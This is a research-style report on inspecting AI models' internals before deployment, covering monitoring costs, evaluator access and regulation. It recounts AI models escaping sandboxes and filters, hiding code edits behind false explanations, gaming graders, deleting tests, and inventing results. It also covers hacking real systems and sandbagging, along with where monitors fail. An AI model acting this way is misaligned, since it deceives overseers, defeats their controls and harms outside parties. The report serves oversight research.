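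In a separate behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. Its automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and a small testing group could not reproduce the variety of real work. The one-day limit also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

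Rarity made the task harder still. Monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions. Anthropic's standard audit had 2,300 sessions. If each session had a 0.01% chance of containing such an attempt, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²³⁰⁰ ≈ 21%

Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and at that rate the chance falls to 0.23%. The real chances were probably higher, because audit scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour. But more inspection during those 24 hours would have faced the same difficulty, unless the problem had left some sign in the model's internals during ordinary runs.

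Training records showed that the model had tried to bypass network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same technique as in the escape test. Each time it succeeded, it used the access to find a shortcut to its task. Anthropic said that such signs had raised some concern, but that it had been unclear how they would carry over to real use.

Anthropic still thought the gate was worthwhile and promised to repeat it, with practice runs and more tests inside the software its agents use. It gave this review its own section in the August risk report.

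The model passed the gate for internal use, but Anthropic decided not to offer it to the general public. On 7 April it announced that only selected partners would get the model, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic based the decision on Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, not on what inspectors had found in its activations.

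### Signs of concealment

Inspection became more useful once Anthropic had specific incidents to explain. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would later run with greater privileges. It designed the code to delete itself, and in a code comment it gave a harmless reason for this, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. Its activations suggested a different reason, since sparse autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool that describes activations in English produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

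In another incident, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. It wrote that part of the plan in its reasoning, so someone reading it could have caught the deception. Inspection also suggested that the model came across the answer by accident, because no worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

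Two inspection tools can also give different impressions of the same act. When a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permission setting, the model planned a script that would let the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the English descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model's circumvention of a check but did not show that it thought this was wrong. An inspector who saw only the features could easily have reported an intent to deceive.

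These readings are good evidence about individual episodes, which Anthropic chose because the model had behaved badly. To use the same features as a detector, Anthropic would also need to know how often they are active when an agent is cleaning up its files for legitimate reasons.

Anthropic searched samples of training transcripts. It recorded each feature's highest value in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Each feature therefore flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, and 20 independent features would together flag about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). A Claude-based program removed uninteresting cases, such as those where the model was only reading about deception, and researchers reviewed the most concerning of the rest. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way.

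In some training episodes, inspection found apparent reasoning about graders that the model's text would not have revealed. In one, the instructions prohibited macros, a kind of small program. The model used them anyway and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model never mentioned a grader, but the variable appeared in the English descriptions as a trick to mislead code checks. In another episode, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and the descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of word positions. The sparse autoencoder showed no sign of a grader, possibly because it was too small to learn such a feature. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about graders affected what the model did.

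### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

Published rates of unspoken test awareness range from below 1% to 29%, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Mythos Preview | Audit conversations with unspoken awareness in at least one turn |
| 7.6% | Mythos Preview | Single turns in the audit with any awareness, spoken or unspoken |
| 6.5% | Mythos Preview | Probably the part of the 7.6% that only the English descriptions revealed |
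| 0.3% | Mythos Preview | Single turns in real internal coding sessions with unspoken awareness |
| 16% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Runs of one coding test in which any of 50 sampled activations had a description that mentioned a test |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed audit transcripts that openly mentioned testing. It then read the activation at the start of each of the model's turns. The turns were too ambiguous to classify in 9.4% of cases.

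The figures of 29% and 7.6% are compatible. If each turn independently had a 7% chance of showing unspoken awareness, a five-turn conversation would have about a 30% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.93⁵).

Anthropic examined 465 real coding sessions, with about 2,700 turns, and found unspoken awareness in seven turns. At most seven sessions, or 1.5%, were affected, compared with 29% of audit conversations. Part of this gap may come from the subject matter. The audits included threats of shutdown and attempts to buy uranium, and Anthropic acknowledged that real high-stakes situations might also produce more of these readings than ordinary coding does.

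Anthropic considered 29% low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model. It saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios with the most awareness and the others, and suppressing the awareness only modestly increased misbehaviour. Both results support this judgement. But Anthropic had not applied the new method to earlier models, so nobody could tell whether 29% was unusually high. A second measure, a probe, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

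### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and released Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Inspection covered far more of training this time. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. An AI investigator then used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state seemed inconsistent with what it wrote.

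In one such case, during an audit, the model had been told not to access the internet directly. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. This appears in the descriptions as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anyone who read the command closely could have suspected a deliberate bypass, but the internal evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely.

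Inspection sometimes pointed to a more mundane cause for behaviour that could have looked like deliberate underperformance. In one case, the model was told to search a body of research papers exhaustively, but it stopped after one search and declared that there was nothing relevant. The descriptions of its internals referred to running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left, so it may have stopped partly because it mistakenly believed it was running out.

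The most extensive investigation concerned the model's awareness of being graded. This awareness was common in coding tasks where Anthropic thought a model could exploit an AI grader, and it increased during training, but it was low in real internal use. When researchers suppressed it, the model less often announced how carefully it was following instructions, but they saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. Anthropic changed its description of the model but made no changes to training in direct response, which was reasonable because the known effects were mostly on style. However, the study used a version that differed from the final model in important ways, so it is weaker evidence about the model customers received.

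Anthropic also compared three measures of test awareness: probes, English descriptions, and asking the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test. All three gave higher readings for audits than for real use, and the highest for scenarios that another Claude model judged suspicious. But across the audit transcripts, the measures agreed only weakly. Probe readings for audits based on real coding sessions were similar to those for real use, while the other two measures still identified these audits as tests. An inspector using only probes could have concluded that these audits were realistic enough.

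Anthropic said it remained fairly confident in its ability to test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems, and it rated the risk as very low. The system card's summary originally said "low", which Anthropic corrected on 25 June.

### The cybersecurity incidents as a test

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that challenged that confidence. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

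The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its own tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Mythos 5. The institute later replayed one scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

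Anthropic had already reported the underlying tendency in June: Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, interpreted its permissions too broadly, and probed sandbox boundaries when its task did not require it. Monitors had also caught it disguising a network request to get past a proxy, while it wrote in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. Inspectors had found internal signs that it recognised some of its actions as forbidden. But the assessment underestimated how much harm the same tendency could do when a model skilled at hacking was given an attack to carry out and a way to reach real targets.

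In the system card for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low and attributed the change to uncertainty created by the incidents. The earlier findings from inside the model had not led it to change its official view of the risk. Anthropic also added tests with tasks that a model could complete only by breaching its sandbox.

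In later tests with a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 reached outside it 39% of the time and Mythos 5.1 still did so 21% of the time, Help Net Security reported. These rates don't predict how often real escapes would happen, but they are high enough that a behavioural test could probably have exposed much of the problem before June if Anthropic had built the right scenarios. This weakens the incidents as an argument for mandatory inspection.

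Inspection could help determine whether the model in the institute's replay believed that its target was real, which the replay left unresolved. The model might have believed this and attacked anyway, or it might have dismissed the statement as part of the test. The first explanation would be far more alarming. In an early version of Mythos 5.1, inspectors found cases in which the model seemed to regard its environment as fake, recognised an opportunity to take an unauthorised action, and took it. Similar readings from the replay, if reliable, would help distinguish the two explanations.

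### Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied its inspection tools mainly to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. It grouped the results into ten patterns, including one in which the model acted as though a user had given approval when the user had not. In a typical example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had no means of running the code. A careful reader could have worked out that the claim was false, but the tools also produced descriptions saying that the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the result, which suggests that it was not simply confused about what it had done.

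Anthropic saw no sign of significant misalignment in the ten patterns and released the model. All the activations came from an early version, so the findings could not establish whether the released model behaved the same way. Anthropic checked for sandbagging using text alone, by having another model grade 800 transcripts. An outside tester watched Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

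Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Test awareness seemed to shape a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to cheema. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted scores of 6 or higher. The 43% cannot be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because that figure included any unspoken awareness at the start of a turn, whether or not it seemed to affect anything.

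This awareness made the model's behaviour harder to predict, and the internal evidence reduced Anthropic's stated confidence. Anthropic still kept its risk assessment at low and released the model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

During testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, but in response OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions longer.

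Concern about Astra's own hacking ability led to a further delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training.

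One of OpenAI's new safeguards, "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models, resembles Anthropic's gate. OpenAI also began monitoring everything these models do, including their chains of thought. The two companies differ more in the evidence they publish. Anthropic describes what its inspectors found in activations, while OpenAI reports how monitorable its models' written reasoning is. OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in monitorability, much as Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 despite that model's figures on test awareness.

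OpenAI's measure is easier to validate, because researchers can check a monitor's verdicts against misbehaviour confirmed by other means. They cannot check in the same way whether Mythos Preview was really reasoning about a grader. But OpenAI's measure depends on what a model writes, so when a model writes less, the measure can show only that the blind spot is growing. OpenAI also monitors its models with activation probes, but it has described their role in much less detail than Anthropic has its inspection results.

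GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a developer withholding a model from the public because of its propensities. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the model's conduct, which shows that behavioural evidence can stop a release even when a company is under heavy pressure to ship. By contrast, the only restriction on an entire model in the Mythos series was due to its hacking ability.

Google DeepMind's best-known contribution is research on inspection methods. For example, it compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes on Gemma 2, an open model. Other researchers can repeat such work, which is an advantage over a system card. But the work shows how well a method performs on an older model, not what inspectors found in a new Gemini model or how the findings affected its release.

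### Whether outsiders can check the findings

Criticism of the Mythos 5.2 figures shows how hard it is to interpret inspection results from a published summary. cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear even how common test awareness was. Anthropic reported only the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and awareness with no apparent effect on the model's choices, so the remaining 57% of transcripts might contain almost no awareness or a great deal of it.

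The 43% figure also depends on a judge model's opinion that awareness influenced a choice, and it doesn't show how the choice changed. Readers need to know how it changed because, under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

thezvi has a broader complaint, that Anthropic's judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but his question about what result would have changed Anthropic's mind applies to inspection too. If 43% was acceptable, readers cannot tell whether 60% would have been.

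Outsiders also depend on Anthropic's choice of examples. The episodes in its system cards are a small selection, and many come from early versions. Anthropic warns that the English descriptions can contain invented details. Readers without access to the model cannot run a second tool on the same transcript or look for episodes that would contradict the published ones.

Anthropic has tried to provide some assurance by asking Claude Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment assessment for Mythos 5, with access to many internal discussions. The model judged the draft fair, but noted that it omitted some problems that staff had found and fixed during development and gave less detail in a few places because of commercial sensitivity. Anthropic thought the review slightly too positive. Mythos Preview also mistakenly described the assessment as being about its own alignment.

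A review by the developer's own model provides only weak assurance, but the omissions it identified are important. A fault that inspectors found and engineers then fixed would be some of the best evidence that inspection is useful. A card that covers only the finished model may leave such faults out. Anthropic could report these cases without revealing its weights. It could also publish the full distribution of awareness scores, the rule for selecting transcripts, and the model version that produced each result.

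## Time, cost and access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator who wanted to check Anthropic's findings would need access to the model's activations, tools built for that model, and time before the release. A developer inspecting its own model has the access but still needs the tools and the time. The costs come from building the tools, running them, interpreting the results and delaying the release. Running the tools on a fixed set of transcripts is cheap. Skilled staff and delay probably cost more, but most figures for these are guesses.

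### Building tools for each model

Probes are the cheapest tools to build. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports its costs in unusual detail. The researchers spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including the language models they compared with their probes. Generating the artificial training data took about three hours, and training the probes took up to two hours on one chip once the activations were stored. Storing the project's 414 gigabytes of data cost less than $10 a month. All the models were open and much smaller than frontier models.

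Long transcripts make probes more expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as using short prompts, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. If each activation has 10,000 numbers and each number takes two bytes, a million-token transcript produces 20 gigabytes of activations from a single layer. The researchers avoided most of this cost by designing probes that could be trained on short prompts and used on long ones. Developers inspecting agents will face the same problem, since agents' sessions can be very long.

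Sparse autoencoders can take far more computing and storage. Google DeepMind (2024) built a set of them for the Gemma 2 models, using about 15% as much computing as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Google DeepMind (2025) built the next set for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights. That set required about 110 petabytes of storage and had over a trillion weights. Both were large collections for other researchers to use. A release check might need autoencoders for only one or two layers of one model, so these figures are a poor guide to the computing and storage it would need.

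Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training natural language autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, excluding the warm start and any failed attempts. The researchers warn that the full process may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models, although Anthropic has evidently done this for several of its own. Anthropic usually starts from an early version of the model, and the resulting tool seems to work on related versions too, so a developer can do much of the building before the final model exists.

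### Running the tools, and what this means for sampling

The following illustration uses an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and activations of 10,000 numbers. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 200 billion in total. Call this one model step. A linear probe needs about 20,000 operations to score one activation, so its share of the work is

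20,000 / 200,000,000,000 = 1/10,000,000

A verbaliser, the part of a natural language autoencoder that writes the descriptions, is as large as the model itself. If it writes 200 tokens, it needs about 200 model steps for each activation it describes. Anthropic's verbalisers write about 500 tokens, which takes about 500 steps. A sparse autoencoder with a million features falls in between, at about a tenth of a step. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, which took the model 10,000 steps, the extra work would be:

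| Method | Positions read | Extra model steps | Compared with the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 10,000 | 0.001 | One ten-millionth |
| Sparse autoencoder, 1 million features | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Verbaliser, 200 tokens each | 50 | 10,000 | The same |
| Verbaliser, 500 tokens each | 50 | 25,000 | 2.5 times |
| Verbaliser, 500 tokens each | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 500 times |

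These rough figures exclude data transfer and another model's grading of the descriptions, but they show why a developer can run a probe on everything and a verbaliser only on a sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token during a reinforcement learning run, and impractical to describe every position in a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

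Random sampling is a poor way to find something brief. Suppose signs of concealment appear at 20 of the 10,000 positions. The chance that 50 random positions include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To raise the chance to 95%, the inspector would have to read about 1,500 positions, which would cost about 75 times as much as the original run. Even then, the concealment might not appear in the verbaliser's output.

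It is better to let a cheap method choose most of the positions for a verbaliser to describe. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on harmful prompts. A probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones went to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. An inspector could likewise run probes at every position and have a verbaliser describe the highest-scoring ones, along with positions just before important actions. The sample should also include some random positions, so that passages the probes miss have a chance of being read.

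Even the verbaliser is affordable for a fixed set of transcripts. Anthropic's standard audit of Claude Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions, and reading 50 positions in each would take 57.5 million steps of the imaginary model. This would take about 32 chip-hours if each chip performed 100 trillion useful operations a second. A model 50 times larger would need about 1,600 chip-hours, costing less than $5,000 at the same assumed price. Computing cost is therefore a weak reason to skip inspection before a release, though it does justify not requiring verbalisers to cover all of training.

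### Interpreting the results

People have to interpret the readings, which is slow. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise, the blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models. At an assumed $150 an hour, that labour would cost $36,000, far more than the computing in the illustration above.

False alarms can add many hours of review. Suppose a probe checks an agent ten times during each task, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People would have to review about 400 of every 1,000 harmless tasks, instead of the 50 someone might expect from the 5% rate. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours instead of 12.5.

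In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found related problems with probes in an experiment on a small open model working as an agent. The agent attempted each task ten times, and some of the tool results it received contained hidden malicious instructions. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks produced false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of them. Another probe had a 92% chance of scoring a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one, which is excellent by the usual measure. But with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had obeyed the malicious instructions.

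By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and at least 299 to keep it below 1%. Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing false alarms, which depends heavily on who reviews them.

### The cost of delay

Inspection delays a release only if it takes longer than the other tests running at the same time, or if it flags the model. Suppose a developer releases four sound models a year, the method wrongly flags 10% of sound models, and each investigation takes 20 working days. False alarms would delay releases by an average of eight working days a year in total. About two years in three would have no false alarms, and in the others at least one sound model would be delayed by 20 working days.

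Outsiders can only guess what a month's delay to release would cost, because that depends on sales forecasts and competitors' plans that companies keep private. Users would also lose out by waiting, especially if the new model were better at finding security flaws. Computing costs are well documented, but only for small or open models, so estimates for frontier models have to be extrapolated from those. The staff costs here use assumed hourly rates.

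### Where checks could sit

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing just before release, as makers of cars and toys do, is the wrong approach for powerful AI because a model can cause harm before customers use it. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, and AI agents with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, along with better forecasting, stronger security and more openness about unreleased models.

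The incidents of 2026 support METR's argument, since models broke into outside systems during testing and reached the internet during training. But inspecting a model's internals helps mainly with the danger from misaligned agents. It cannot prevent theft of the model, and it reveals little about how an employee intends to use it. METR points out that a company can end misuse by withdrawing a model from use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist.

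A developer can spread the work over several stages:

| Stage | Suitable inspection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Probes on most transcripts, with slower tools for the ones they flag | The model keeps changing, and correcting it with the scores can spoil the detector |
| Before wide internal use | Prepared probes, a steered audit and close reading of the worst transcripts | There is little time; Anthropic's gate lasted 24 hours |
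| Before public release | The main experiments repeated on the final version, with outside evaluators | It is too late to prevent harm from internal use |
| After a later change | The same inputs run through the old and new versions, followed by a study of the differences | A flaw that both versions share produces no difference |

Checking only what has changed since the last version is attractive because most of the tools and test cases already exist. It works best if the earlier version was inspected thoroughly. Otherwise, a developer could make many small updates without anyone looking for flaws that were there from the start.

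*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. Each conclusion would state the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse after an important change. People do not yet agree on how large a change has to be to count, so an inspection rule would have to set that threshold.

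### The case against tying requirements to releases

Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (August 2025) that a public release is a bad deadline for safety requirements. Companies rush to release models, so anything that blocks a release comes under great pressure to be finished on time, whatever its quality. Safety researchers would waste effort on hurried work. The deadline could also encourage people to treat a model as safe until its release, even though most of the risk probably comes from internal use. And a company could avoid the requirement by never releasing its most capable model.

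Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports, or reports due within about a month of a release. These would also cover models that a company has used internally for some time, if they are much more capable than its public ones. He doesn't want the requirements to apply before internal use, because he thinks the rush would be even worse than with requirements before release and companies would resist more strongly. His proposal partly relies on evidence about one model to assess the next, which he accepts as long as progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough for any model the company might train in the next six months.

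The point about rushing is convincing, and Anthropic's one-day gate had this problem. But Greenblatt was writing mainly about disclosure, and a report can still be useful a month late. A check meant to stop a dangerous model has to happen before the model is used. The margin he relies on has also shrunk. If AI progress is now about 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, a margin meant to last six months would last a little over three.

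Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests instead applying rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, and focusing more on their procedures than on the properties of each model. This would cover unreleased models without anyone having to decide what counts as a release.

These ideas fit together fairly well. The slow work, such as building tools, planting flaws to test them and reviewing the methods with outsiders, could follow a quarterly schedule and always include the strongest internal model. Each new model would then need only a short, prepared check before wide internal use and another before release. Staff would still be rushed during these checks, but they would have their methods ready.

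### Three levels of outside access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators, designed to match terms in the European Union's code of practice. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time, and each higher level includes everything from the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suggested use |
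|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; the chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, summary of the company's own tests | At least 20 | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; the probabilities of possible next tokens | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 | Large gains in capability |
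| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines | Detailed make-up of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Very large gains, or releases that depend on the results |

AL2, the middle level of access, is useful because it would let outsiders fine-tune a model on a few correct answers, which was the most effective way to expose sandbagging in the UK exercise. Probes, verbalisers and steering require AL3. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2, but when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's later agreement with OpenAI goes further.

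Time is often the tighter limit. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Three days is too short to build a probe, test it on planted flaws and investigate its alarms, so full access to activations would be largely wasted in that time. If the evaluation runs longer, the developer may keep training the model while the evaluators study an older version. The evaluators could do the slow work on that version and keep a few days to repeat the main tests on the final one.

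### Protecting weights and methods

The most serious risk of deeper access is that someone could steal the weights and run the model without the company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that next-token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that an evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that safeguards from other industries could reduce most of the risk.

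Evaluators also need to keep their test cases and detectors secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer cannot observe, and its promise not to keep the test data or train on it without permission.

The simplest protection is a secure room at the company, where evaluators would work under supervision on devices that the company issues and monitors. Companies use similar "clean rooms" during mergers, when each side needs to study the other's confidential data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site work the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations suggest that on-site work has since become more practical, at least for a few trusted groups.

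Remote work exposes the model to hackers, including those working for governments. Tlaie and Farrell therefore discuss de facto white-box access, which lets evaluators run any analysis but not copy the weights. The evaluator sends a program to the developer's servers and receives only the results.

Limiting how much data can leave the servers would make the weights much harder to steal. At two bytes per weight, the imaginary model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. If the evaluator could take out one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take 200 days, but the same allowance would cover 50,000 activations a day. The limit would not protect every secret, since anyone who receives an activation learns how many numbers it contains. Returning only probe scores would reveal less, but evaluators could check less for themselves.

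Secure enclaves could protect both sides. These are sealed parts of a chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK institute have tested enclaves for this purpose, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Enclaves are promising, but it is too early to make a rule that depends on them.

Apollo Research proposes steerable endpoints for steering experiments. An endpoint is an address through which one program sends requests to another. A steerable endpoint would let an evaluator without access to the model's weights ask the developer's server to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, run a scenario and return the model's response. To be useful, the endpoint should accept steering directions that the evaluator supplies, including random and irrelevant ones. An evaluator limited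 to the developer's own direction could repeat the developer's experiment but could not check whether the direction also made the model friendlier.

### Equal access for outside evaluators

Apollo's main proposal is to give outside evaluators access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own tests relied on. The developer could refuse only if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would work just as well. For example, in its own audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested, so this rule would have let outside evaluators do the same.

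The rule would benefit Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, but it also has other advantages. Lawmakers would not have to choose a particular inspection method, and outsiders would get better access as developers' methods improved. A company would also find it hard to argue that outsiders checking its safety case didn't need a method the case relied on.

An equal-access rule would not require a company that never inspected its model's internals to give outsiders any access to them, and it would give a company considering inspection a reason not to start. The rule therefore needs a minimum level of access. Apollo suggests one that includes the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and access to activations.

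Developers can reasonably object that every additional person with deep access is a security risk, and that supervising outsiders takes time from staff preparing the release. They may also say that their own testers work with a model for months and know its training history, so giving outsiders equivalent access could mean giving them access to almost everything. OpenAI's dispute with Apollo shows how hard it is to agree on a boundary. The security objection is strongest against handing over weights and much weaker against a remote interface. The objection about staff time is harder to answer, but a standard contract and one employee assigned to the evaluators would help, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

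Evaluators also need enough money to use their access. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several weeks to a few months, based mostly on queries, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit lasting months, with partial access to internals, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous oversight with full white-box access might cost several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". The more expensive audits also cover a company's security and management, so inspecting a single model could cost much less.

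Legal risk could deter outside evaluators even if someone paid them. A lawsuit over a missed danger could ruin an audit firm, which is usually much smaller than the company it examines. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest models, which most need outside inspection. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted standards.

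## What laws and company policies require, and how a requirement could be worded

Neither EU nor US law makes inspection of a model's internals a condition of release. The closest provision is in a voluntary European code, under which evaluators should get access to activations and gradients where appropriate. The European Commission can also demand such access for its own investigations. US rules rely on published safety plans, incident reports and cooperation with government testers, and mostly let companies choose their methods.

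### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted in 2025, gives these companies one way to meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other methods. Even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

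Signatories must complete a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that run the model evaluations in that assessment must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. The list also includes the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The suggested time for most evaluations is at least 20 working days.

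Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to outsiders. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as their own staff, and must give them adequate access, information and time. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, and there must be no known difference, for example in design or propensities, that would materially increase the risk.
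- The signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models depends partly on low benchmark scores, which a model could produce by sandbagging. This exception will probably rarely apply to a new frontier model, since such models usually outscore their predecessors. The exception for failed searches could matter more, because few organisations can analyse a frontier model's activations.

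The words "as appropriate" limit the provision much more than either exception. Evaluators should get the access their evaluations need, but nobody has to plan an evaluation that needs activations. If a team runs only behavioural tests, the signatory can argue that black-box access is adequate. Signatories must also consider the security risks of deeper access.

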